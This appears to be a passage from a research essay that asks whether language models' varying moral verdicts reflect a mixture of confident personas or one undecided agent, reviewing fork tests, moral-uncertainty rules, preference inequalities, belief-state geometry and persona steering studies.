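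Much of each direction was common to all four domains. Armstrong removed this shared direction across a band of layers by replacing the state's value along it with an average from ordinary text. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75%. This suggests that an answer leaves behind something fairly general, closer to a record of having said "Yes" than to a detailed description of the person who would say it. Such a record can still affect questions differently, and Armstrong found that the sign of a coupling depended mainly on how the shared direction affected the answer to the second question. However, removing the direction also changed 40% of one Qwen3 model's answers to questions asked on their own, even with a precaution that avoided most of the damage to ordinary text prediction.

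The direction of influence also depends on the prompt. In one version of Qwen3 4B, 12% of couplings were positive when the model answered as a survey respondent and 81% when it answered as a helpful assistant. Two experiments on the same model could therefore produce correlations of opposite sign if their system prompts differed by one sentence.

### Copying a conversation

A fork test is a more direct way to look for a stored choice. In the running example, suppose the experimenter copies the conversation just before the first verdict. If the run already has a speaker, both copies have the same one, and they give the same verdict with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If the verdict depends only on the text, the copies are equivalent to two separate runs, because nothing has varied yet, and they agree about 52% of the time.

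If the experimenter forks after a first verdict of "permissible", the difference becomes small. Two copies would then give the same verdict on the lie 90.5% of the time with a stored speaker and 85% of the time without one. A hidden choice is therefore easiest to detect before the text gives any sign of it.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* describes such a test in a game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. This could not happen if it had chosen an object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues note that this is easy to fix by having the chatbot record its object in a hidden monologue, or in code in the visible conversation.

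Shkolnikov ran a simpler version on two recent open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He gave each model ten options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run that reached this point had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice that another lacked. When the models later had to name their choice, they gave answers spread over the ten options. When the prompt instead gave number 8 as the secret choice, the models put about 99.9% of their probability on it. When the sampling program picked an option and Shkolnikov left it in the text, later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

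When asked why they had made a choice, the models also gave reasons that fitted whichever option the sampling program had happened to select. If the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason, they gave that reason. A model that says it answered "permissible" because it values mercy over promises may likewise be producing a reason to fit a verdict already in the text.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told each of 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. Instead of asking for the number, they asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, repeating each question 200 times. If an honest player has a number in mind, the shares of "yes" answers must add up to 1. Most of the models denied every number, so their totals were close to 0. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but this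 rose to 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and fell to 0.08 with twenty. With two numbers, the case most like a choice between two verdicts, it never said yes to either.

In a second game, GPT-4o answered up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. It avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored object, but GPT-4o still avoided them in only 27.5% of games when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings. Most of the contradictions must have had another cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects, so the number game is the better evidence.

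### Hangman

Baldelli and colleagues proved a formal version of this idea for games, such as Hangman, in which a host chooses a secret and must answer every question by a fixed rule that depends on it. If the host's replies depend only on the public conversation, the host can't guarantee both that more than one secret remains possible and that every reply fits one secret fixed at the start.

Suppose the conversation so far fits both GALAXY and JUNGLE, and the player asks whether the word contains an A. A host who chose GALAXY must say yes, and a host who chose JUNGLE must say no. But the public conversation is the same in both cases, so a host that relies on it alone has the same probability of saying yes in both. That probability can't be 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so such a host can't meet both requirements, even if it answers randomly.

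Despite the theorem, a text-only host can play games that look perfect. If GALAXY and JUNGLE are equally likely, the host can say yes to the letter A half of the time and then continue as if the word were GALAXY. A player who sees only finished games couldn't tell that the host had no stored word. But suppose the player forks the game and asks "Is it GALAXY?" in one copy and "Is it JUNGLE?" in the other. A host with a stored word says yes exactly once. A text-only host answers each copy independently, so it says yes exactly once in half of the forked games, twice in a quarter and never in a quarter.

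Baldelli and colleagues ran this kind of test on four open-weight models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from the Qwen3 family. One task was Hangman. In the other, the model played a patient with a secret illness while a simulated medical student asked about symptoms. After four turns, the researchers forked the conversation. In one copy they asked the model for its secret, and in the others they asked about five candidates that fitted everything said so far, one of which was the secret just revealed. A model passed if it confirmed that secret and denied the other four. A text-only host that assigned all five the same probability would pass 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%, of the time.

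The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed. "Reasoning kept" means the software retained all the model's earlier reasoning. "Private notes" is the simplest version of their most reliable design, in which a separate step rewrites a short hidden memory after each turn.

| Task and model | Public text only | Reasoning kept | Private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 |
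| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 82 | 56 |

Forking after two, six or eight turns made little difference in a repeat of the Hangman test with the larger GPT-OSS model. Four commercial or academic memory systems passed between 0% and 14% of Hangman games and between 0% and 50% of diagnosis games. These systems mostly store what people have said in the conversation, which doesn't help if the secret was never stated there.

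Models failed by leaking the secret into the public conversation, confirming several candidates, denying the revealed secret while confirming another, or denying everything. The smaller GPT-OSS model usually denied everything, while the larger one often confirmed several words in Hangman. Qwen3 32B tended to leak the illness, which partly explains why private notes helped it so little.

A text-only model can also pass a fork test without having stored anything, if it would give the same answer in nearly every copy. The larger GPT-OSS model had strong favourites, often naming "planet" in Hangman and sarcoidosis as the illness. Similarly, a model that almost always says "permissible" will usually give matching verdicts in two copies. Fork tests are therefore informative mainly about questions that separate runs answer differently.

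In a word-guessing game in November 2025, Gemini 3 settled on a secret word but didn't keep it for the next turn. The summary of its reasoning in the first turn gave the word as GALAXY. When the player asked whether there was an A, the next summary gave the word as JUNGLE, and Gemini said no. The second turn had continued from the public conversation, which contained only six blanks.

### Speakers that form as the text grows

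For a model that reads only the visible text, these arguments and experiments are evidence against the literal version of the speaker mixture, in which something picks a speaker before the answer begins. The distributional version is consistent with them because its weights for A and B depend only on the text, regardless of who wrote it. This version predicts that the chatbot will name different objects when the user regenerates the reveal, that forced verdicts will work like sampled ones, and that copies made before the first verdict will agree only 52% of the time.

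The objection to a speaker picked in advance also applies to an agent that silently settles its view at the start of a run. If a user tells a model to make up its mind about the promise and reply only "done", every run that reaches "done" is in the same state, so the agent can't have decided on "permissible" in one run and "impermissible" in another. It may lean towards one of them, but the lean is the same in all runs. To reach different verdicts in different runs, the agent has to write something down.

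A model may commit to a verdict before stating it. If a reply opens with "A promise to the dying is sacred", the verdict may be nearly certain several sentences before it appears. To test this, an experimenter could have the model complete the reply a hundred times from the beginning, and a hundred times from the end of each sentence, and record how the verdicts split. They might split 59–41 before the first sentence and 4–96 after it. This would show where in the text the commitment formed, but either a narrowing set of speakers or one agent making up its mind as it writes could produce these numbers.

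## Choices that confident speakers would never make

An undecided agent that has to pick one of two verdicts can sound as if it has made up its mind. Given a third option, or several linked questions, it may make choices that no confident speaker would. But these choices distinguish it from a mixture of confident speakers only if we first specify what those speakers believe. Otherwise, there can be a speaker for every possible answer, and some mixture of them will match any set of answer frequencies.

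### A third option

Suppose someone promised a dying friend that they would burn all the friend's letters. The friend's daughter, who has little else to remember her parent by, now begs for them. The person can burn the letters, give them to her, or divide them by burning the most private ones and giving her the rest. The table shows how two moral theories might value these options. It also shows each option's expected value for an agent that thinks the theories equally likely, and for one that leans 60–40 towards the theory that puts promises first.

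| Option | Value if promises come first | Value if welfare comes first | Expected value at 50–50 | Expected value at 60–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn | 10 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Give | 0 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Divide | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A speaker who is sure of either theory picks the option it values at 10. An agent that maximises expected value divides the letters whenever its confidence in each theory is between 0.2 and 0.8. Two confident speakers with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would therefore burn the letters in about 60% of runs, give them away in about 40%, and hardly ever divide them, whereas the agent would divide them every time. The test needs only one question per run, so no earlier answer can affect the result.

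Philosophers first used cases like this for doubt about facts. Donald Regan proposed one in 1980. In the version usually discussed, floodwater threatens ten miners who are all in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. In 1991 Frank Jackson described a doctor with three drugs for a skin complaint. The first relieves it, another cures it completely, and the third kills the patient, but the doctor can't tell the last two apart. The doctor should prescribe the first, despite being certain that it isn't the best. Someone who knew which drug was the cure would never prescribe the first, so prescribing it is a sign of doubt.

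### Rules for acting under moral uncertainty

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that we should treat doubt about morality like doubt about facts. If the theories' values are comparable, an agent should maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the calculation in the table. They reject "my favourite theory", the rule of following whichever theory seems most likely to be true, and also the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right. At 60–40, an agent following either rule would burn the letters, and would never divide them, because dividing them is not right under either theory. Under the corresponding rule for facts, Jackson's doctor would risk the patient's life as soon as one of the two unknown drugs seemed slightly more likely to be the cure.

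The calculation also needs a common scale, so that an 8 on one theory counts as much as an 8 on the other. Some theories only rank options. For those, *Moral Uncertainty* compares the agent's decision to an election and uses the Borda method, in which an option earns a point for each option it beats. Burning the letters gets 2 points from the first theory and 0 from the second, giving them away gets 0 and 2, and dividing them gets 1 from each. If the agent has 60% confidence in the first theory and 40% in the second, the weighted scores are 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, so burning wins. Whether an uncertain agent compromises can therefore depend on whether it thinks one option can be better than another by some amount or can only rank above it.

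Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that an undecided agent imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain as though an option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the vote. Without a deal, burning has a 60% chance of winning and giving has a 40% chance. That gamble is worth 6 to the delegates who put promises first and 4 to those who put welfare first. Dividing the letters is worth 8 to both groups, so they agree to it even though every delegate is certain of their own theory. So a compromise is evidence against a single confident speaker answering alone in each run, but different parts of the model might still take different sides.

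### What a compromise shows

The absence of a compromise doesn't show that the speakers are confident, because some uncertain agents never compromise either. One that follows its favourite theory burns the letters every time, and one that uses Thompson sampling burns them in 60% of runs and gives them away in the other 40%, just as the two speakers do.

If a model divided the letters in 30% of runs, a defender of the mixture could add a third confident speaker, one who likes compromises, with a weight of 0.3. An experimenter can estimate how much weight such speakers would need by asking the model to choose between two options at a time. Someone sure of either theory prefers dividing the letters to only one of the extremes. In a mixture of such speakers, the share who prefer dividing to burning and the share who prefer dividing to giving therefore add up to 1 (0.4 + 0.6 in the example). If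 the two shares add up to more than 1, the excess is the smallest possible weight of speakers who like dividing best. The agent that maximises expected value always prefers dividing to either extreme, so its shares add up to 2.

Even a model that always compromises might not be in doubt. A pluralist who is certain that promises and welfare both matter, and weighs them 60 to 40, would do the same sums as an agent who is split 60 to 40 over which theory is true. The two differ in how much they would give up to learn more, which *Moral Uncertainty* calls the value of moral information. If the uncertain agent could find out which theory was true, it would get 10 every time instead of 8, so it should be willing to give up as much as 2 to find out. The pluralist has nothing to find out, so it should give up nothing. To test for this difference, an experimenter might let the model hear the best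 arguments on each side before deciding, but only if it gives something up.

Assistants may also choose middle options out of habit. The experimenter could test for this by making the compromise worse, for example by letting the daughter keep only one envelope. At 60–40, the doubtful agent should abandon the compromise once its expected value falls below 6. A model that still chose it at a value of 3 on both theories would be choosing it because it looks moderate. The models that escalated most of the Moral Machine dilemmas may have had a similar habit. Claude's moderate answers on Wang and Koch's seven-point scale are closer to what an undecided agent would give, but choosing the middle of a scale doesn't require giving anything up.

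### The ranking inequality

The test with the letters assumes that we know how much each speaker values each option. A weaker assumption is that every speaker has some consistent ranking, whatever it may be. Someone who ranks a above b and b above c must then rank a above c. For a mixture of such speakers, the frequencies of their choices must satisfy

P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1

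For a single speaker, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1. The total could reach 2 only if the speaker preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, which a consistent ranking rules out. Since the total is at most 1 for each speaker, it is also at most 1 on average, whatever their weights.

Suppose a model prefers a to b in 70% of runs, b to c in 70%, and c to a in 70%. Then P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. No mixture of consistent rankings can produce this, because for any such mixture the sum is at most 1. With about 250 runs per comparison, an estimate of 1.1 would be two standard errors above that limit. Each comparison can have its own run, so that one answer doesn't influence the next. The test assumes that the speakers' weights are the same for all three comparisons.

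The speakers in the running example depart from their usual view 5% of the time, which the inequality doesn't allow for. If every speaker departs from its ranking with probability at most ε on each comparison, the limit rises to 1 + ε. For speakers like A and B, the limit is 1.05, so the 70% cycle still rules them out.

Breaking the inequality and having preferences that go in a circle are different things. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets a student at the nearest of three places. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. Her choices seem to go in a circle, but she ranks the three places consistently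 on any one day, and the total is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which the inequality allows. A second professor makes the first two choices 90% of the time and prefers the alumni centre to the coffee shop 70% of the time. Her preferences don't go in a circle, but the total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce her choices.

### Testing the inequality in people

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people's preferences between gambles went in a circle. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed his main experiment and found that six of the eight participants had broken the inequality, but only one by more than chance could easily explain. They then had 18 students choose between gambles from three sets of five, repeating every pair 20 times. Only one student broke the inequality by a statistically significant amount, on two of the three sets. Regenwetter and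 colleagues concluded that people's preferences vary but are generally consistent at any given moment.

Birnbaum (2011) objected in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that someone can satisfy the inequality without ever being consistent. In his example, a person answers all three questions 100 times. In 66 rounds they prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and in the other 34 they prefer the reverse. Every round is circular, but the total is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98. Three consistent rankings with roughly equal weights would produce almost the same frequencies. Birnbaum therefore wants researchers to examine the whole pattern of answers in each round, and to repeat questions within a round to estimate how often people make mistakes.

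The two sides also disagreed about whether repeated choices are independent, as the statistical test assumes. Birnbaum found that for 15 of the 18 students, answers given close together tended to be more alike than answers given further apart. *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013), which Regenwetter co-wrote, applied a standard test of independence to the same data. Of 540 tests, 17 gave a significant result, fewer than chance alone would produce. It added that the inequality itself doesn't require independent answers.

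Separate runs of a language model are independent by design, so the argument about independence does not apply to them. Birnbaum's first objection still applies, but his remedy needs several answers from the same run, and earlier answers could then affect later ones.

Birnbaum's later work suggests that circular preferences may be more common than the inequality reveals. In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (2020), he analyzed data from 100 people who chose between gambles in 11 sets of three and answered each question twice. On one set, 26 people gave the same circular answers both times. He estimated that, on average across the sets, about 18% of people truly had circular preferences in that direction.

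### Why passing does not show many speakers

If an agent has one ranking but departs from it 30% of the time, the total is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.7, well within the limit. For an agent that answers every question by tossing a fair coin, the total is 0.5. So a model could pass the test without containing more than one speaker.

Birnbaum gives an example in which the two explanations make exactly the same predictions, even for whole patterns of answers. In one, a person draws one of four consistent rankings afresh for each choice. In the other, the person has a single fixed set of preferences and sometimes makes mistakes. Those fixed preferences are circular, so passing the test doesn't even show that the person is consistent.

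The same ambiguity appears in human moral judgment. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a 2025 study that Regenwetter also led, tested 28 people. Everyone's choices fitted both a single noisy ranking and a mixture of rankings, while a single ranking with very little noise fitted badly. A statistical comparison of the models favoured the mixture, which is some evidence that people's moral preferences vary, but the data did not rule out a single noisy ranking.

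### Moral rankings in language models

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test for language models in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as a student copying answers in an exam or a boy throwing rocks at cows. The wrongs were of seven kinds, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, which made 21 pairs. They used six blocks of examples, from the most to the least severe, and presented each pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets across all five models. They read the probability of each choice from the first token of the answer, with reasoning turned off.

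The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets fitted each of three descriptions. The mixture test checks whether any weights on the 5,040 possible rankings of seven wrongs reproduce all 21 probabilities. It is stricter than the three-way inequality, which doesn't capture every constraint once there are more than five options.

| Model | One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time on every pair | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | Mixture of rankings |
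|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |

No mixture of perfectly consistent speakers with fixed weights can reproduce the other 47 sets. This counts against the strictest form of the speaker mixture, but the test makes no allowance for speakers who occasionally depart from their rankings. On one set, GPT-5.2 followed a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair and still failed. This can happen if a model prefers a to b and b to c with probability 0.99 but a to c with probability only 0.95. The total is 1.03, above 1 but below the limit of 1.05 for speakers like A and B. Wasson and colleagues have published all the probabilities, so someone could repeat the three-way test with the looser limit to see how many sets still fail.

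Swapping the two wrongs in each question changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. With Llama 4, on one of the milder blocks, the swap almost exactly reversed the ranking. On 20 of the 21 pairs, the model favoured the same position in the question, whichever wrong was there, though a mistake in recording the swapped order would look the same. The answers in both orders count as following a single ranking at least half the time, so even a consistent ranking may have little to do with morality.

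Averaging hides most of these failures. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed the mixture test, including Gemini, which had failed it on every set. For example, averaging a 70% cycle with its reverse makes all three probabilities 0.5 and lowers the total from 1.1 to 0.5. Studies that pool verdicts over several phrasings or question orders could also make the verdicts appear to come from a set of consistent speakers.

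The failures don't favour a single agent with one ranking either, because in 24 of the 60 sets the model's majority choices didn't fit any single ranking. GPT-5.2 comes closest to having a single ranking, at least within a block. A defender of the speaker mixture could again reply that different questions make different speakers likely, but a mixture whose weights can change that freely would fit all 60 sets.

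### The same question three times in a row

People sometimes give different answers to a question on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people to choose between lotteries. When the researchers repeated questions far apart without saying so, 90% of people gave different answers to the same question at least once. When they asked the same question three times in a row and told people in advance, 71% still did.

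People varied their answers almost only on hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. Most of those who varied their answers to questions repeated in a row said they did it deliberately, often to spread their bets. This made sense because the experimenters paid out on one randomly chosen round. 29% of people paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose for them. In a shorter experiment about dividing money between participants, which is closer to a moral question, 42% varied their answers across three repetitions.

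If the same confident speaker answers all three questions, its verdicts should rarely vary. A or B would give the same verdict all three times in about 86% of runs, against 27% for an agent that decides afresh each time. But Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their result depends on preferences staying fixed between repetitions. If preferences could change from one question to the next, a person who was confident each time could also give varied answers. In a later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) connect the wish to randomise with incomplete preferences, where a person has no settled ranking of the options. Such a person is close to the undecided agent.

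The test is much harder to interpret for a language model because models tend to repeat what they have already written. Suppose an agent is undecided about the promise, but from the second answer onwards it copies its previous verdict 90% of the time and otherwise makes a fresh decision. It would give the same verdict three times in about 91% of runs, so it would look more settled than the confident speakers.

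Repetition can also push a model the other way. Users often repeat a question because they didn't like the answer, so an assistant may treat the second request as a hint to change its answer. The experimenter could compare the promise question with a settled one, such as whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian. People rarely varied their answers unless the choice was hard. If a model varied its answers to both questions, it would probably be reacting to the repetition.

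The coin is a better test for a language model, because it needs only one answer per run. An experimenter could offer the model a coin flip, at a small cost, to decide whether to burn the letters or give them away. A speaker sure of either theory should refuse, since the coin replaces a certain 10 with an average of 5. An undecided agent that maximises expected value should also refuse, because at 50–50 the coin is worth no more than either option. Paying for it would suggest an agent that is undecided and wants to avoid committing itself, as some participants in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment apparently did.

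## What can be learned from inside the model

All the tests so far rely on what a model writes. Anyone who has a model's weights can also examine the network's internal state just before the first token of a verdict. The preceding text determines that state, so it can't contain a speaker who varies from run to run, but it could contain the odds on A and B.

If the model represents a mixture of speakers, its internal state should include something like weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two speakers, and each speaker's settled views. If it represents a single undecided character, the state should instead contain considerations on both sides, such as the friend's trust and the harm of keeping the promise, and somehow represent the conflict between them. Two networks could differ in this way and still give each verdict at the same rate.

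### Two ways to be at 50–50

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small networks on sequences with known hidden causes and looked for those causes inside the networks. In one of their illustrations, a process repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Suppose an observer knows this rule but doesn't know where in the cycle the process starts.

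If the observer sees 0 and then 1, the next digit must be the random one. If they see 1 and then 0, two explanations are equally likely. Either the 0 was the random digit and the next digit must be 0, or the 1 was the random digit and the next digit must be 1.

| Digits seen so far | What comes next | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | A random digit | 50% | 100% |
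| 1, 0 | A certain 0 or a certain 1 | 50% | 25% |

The first row is like an undecided agent, because its next digit is a coin toss. In the second row, the next digit is already fixed but the observer doesn't know what it is, as with two confident speakers.

Shai and colleagues use "belief state" for the observer's probabilities over the hidden steps, which the observer updates by Bayes's rule after every digit. With three hidden steps, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For every sequence, they calculated the correct belief state and recorded the network's internal state, then used linear regression to find a projection from the internal states to the belief states. In theory, the points for one process form an intricate fractal, and a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional state reproduced it closely. When they shuffled the belief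 states among the sequences, the fractal disappeared.

Another process produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next digit. Distances between the network's representations closely fitted the distances between belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not the distances between next-digit probabilities (R² of 0.31). So a network can represent two situations differently even when they imply the same probabilities for the next digit, as it would need to do for the two rows of the table.

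However, this method can't distinguish between two explanations that predict exactly the same text. A belief state contains only what matters for predicting later text, and Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences. Pólya's urn and the matching crowd of fixed speakers are two such processes. To predict either, a network needs only the numbers of "yes" and "no" verdicts so far, so finding those numbers inside it would fit both. Networks with the same output can still work differently. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built network that solves the three-digit task perfectly, but in which the belief states don't appear in linear form. Looking inside a model can therefore distinguish mechanisms, but someone still has to decide which mechanisms count as many speakers.

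### Belief states in language models

Shai and colleagues suggest that the theory extends to people. A model trained on text from many users would have to infer both which user is writing and what state that user is in, much as the author-mixture formula assumes. Their experiments covered only small networks and processes with three to five hidden states.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, moved to six open-weight language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden processes, most of them invented for the study. Over the last 5,000 letters, linear regression recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Balcells and colleagues then changed the part of the internal state that encodes the belief. The models' predictions for the next letter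 moved towards those that the inserted belief implies, and inserting an unrelated belief didn't have this effect. The models therefore seem to use these representations. (They had thousands of letters to learn from, whereas a moral question offers few clues about who is answering, though a model could also draw on what it learned about people in training.)

In one of the four families of processes, belief states and next-letter probabilities carry the same information, so linear regression can't show which of them a network represents. The same problem arises with speakers A and B. If A's weight is w, the next verdict is "permissible" with probability 0.05 + 0.9w, so a formula that seems to recover A's weight may only be recovering the model's probability of answering "permissible" to the next question. In two other families, the internal states contained information about beliefs that next-letter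 probabilities couldn't explain. That extra information is what would distinguish many confident speakers from one undecided agent, but Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the models use it for anything after the next letter.

The search is harder when nobody knows the hidden process. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for triangles and similar shapes among a network's features, but only one group of features passed tests of both prediction and intervention. According to the paper, such a shape can also appear when several features cover different ranges of one variable. For instance, features for "strict", "moderate" and "permissive" might look like three speakers when they are points on one character's scale of opinion.

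### Persona directions and the assistant axis

Other researchers look for characters directly. They have a model write as someone with a certain trait and as someone without it, then subtract the average internal state without the trait from the average with it. The result is a direction called a persona vector. Adding it to the model's internal state as the model writes, which is a form of steering, should strengthen the trait.

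In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3 7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from the base model still steered the fully post-trained version. Results were similar for Apertus 8B, except that most of its base model's vectors for evil had almost no effect after post-training. An assistant thus keeps many of the directions that its base model used for other characters, as the persona selection model predicts.

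In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from engineer to ghost. Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The main dimension ran from fantastical characters to consultants and reviewers, and the default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. They defined the assistant axis as the difference between a model's average internal state as the Assistant and its average across the other roles. When prompted to act as an economist, Qwen 3 32B responded that it was a language model, but when they steered it away from the Assistant, it responded as someone born in São Paulo. Steering two base models towards the Assistant made them take the roles of therapists and consultants more often.

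These results suggest that post-training moves a model towards one region in a space of characters, which is evidence against the idea that the assistant draws on very different people in different runs. They don't help much to explain a 59–41 split, because A and B could both be typical assistants who disagree about promises. The Assistant's position is also an average over many replies, so it can't show whether the replies to a divisive question cluster around one point or two. Lu and colleagues also measured the internal states while the model was writing its reply, when the text might already have contained a verdict.

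### A direction for moral conflict

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers evidence for the rival prediction, that the network represents a conflict. The study examined three base models from the OLMo family, using six "moral foundations" from a psychological theory (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity). For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear classifier to tell sentences about it from matched neutral sentences. Each classifier gives a direction in the network's internal state. The six directions were distinct but related. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic.

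Reblitz-Richardson then found directions for dilemmas, using 20 short scenarios for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. If the model represented a dilemma as only the sum of its two foundations, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane defined by their directions. In the smallest model, an average of 11.8% of a dilemma's direction lay in that plane, compared with 4.4% for planes defined by foundations not involved in the dilemma. The two foundations contributed almost equally. Reblitz-Richardson reads the other 88% as mostly specific to the conflict, and concludes that the model represents moral tension rather than a judgment it has already reached.

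That conclusion goes further than the data. The classifiers separated dilemmas from neutral text, so their directions include anything else that distinguishes the two, and according to the paper, much of the remainder probably reflects narrative style. A large remainder is also normal for this method. When Reblitz-Richardson estimated the care direction in a larger model from a second set of sentences, with only five per foundation, the new direction's cosine similarity with the original was 0.19. Squaring this gives an overlap of about 4%, so one estimate of care left about 96% of the other unexplained, even though no dilemma was involved. Equal contributions from care and authority would also fit a mixture of speakers who each put one of them first.

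A stricter test would compare the nurse's dilemma with a story in which following protocol also relieves the pain, so that care and authority agree. But even a direction that cleanly separated the two stories might only represent that people argue about cases like the nurse's, since that information would help a network predict many confident speakers.

### Strengthening one speaker

An experiment that looks more decisive would strengthen one speaker and test how the verdicts change. It requires an open model with base and post-trained versions, such as OLMo-3 7B. The experimenter has each version write about promises as A, who puts people's welfare first, and as B, who puts rules first, then subtracts one speaker's average activations from the other's to find a direction. They add this direction to the activations while the model reads a dilemma unrelated to promises, up to the last token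 before the verdict. Each run contains only one dilemma, so no earlier answer can carry over, and the direction Armstrong found, which records an answer already given, plays no part.

Suppose that on some dilemma A says "permissible" with probability q(A) and B with probability q(B), which the experimenter measures by asking the base model to answer as each of them. If steering changes A's weight by Δw, the frequency of "permissible" should change by

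Δw × [q(A) − q(B)]

The same Δw has to fit every dilemma. In the table, A's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.92, the change that adding 2 to its log-odds would produce.

| Dilemma | q(A) | q(B) | Frequency before steering | Frequency after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The promise | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| One on which A is stricter | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| One on which A has some doubt | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
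| One on which they agree | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A single character who came to care more about welfare might shift in the same directions, so the sizes of the changes matter. The third dilemma helps most because, in a mixture, the frequency can't exceed A's own 0.70 however strongly the experimenter steers. With a single character, the frequency could keep rising towards 1 as the character gave more and more weight to welfare, provided welfare favoured the action at all.

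Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a reason to expect steering to work on the log-odds. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether various statements were things it would say. Before each question, they showed it up to 128 answers typical of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and steered it at the same time. Their formula is

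log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fitting. But Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of giving the persona's answer equals the model's belief in the persona. Their fit therefore can't show that the model represents a speaker separately from the answer, which is why the experiment above measures A's and B's views independently. The formula also failed under very strong steering, so a frequency that stopped at 0.70 might do so for reasons unrelated to A.

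Moral views can shift together. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned towards different ethical outlooks. The three consequentialist models agreed with 75–84% of utilitarian statements and 13–56% of deontological ones, which judge actions by duties and rules. The three deontological models agreed with 63–96% of the deontological statements and 16–60% of the utilitarian ones. But fine-tuning can create a new speaker, whereas steering should mostly draw on what the network already represents.

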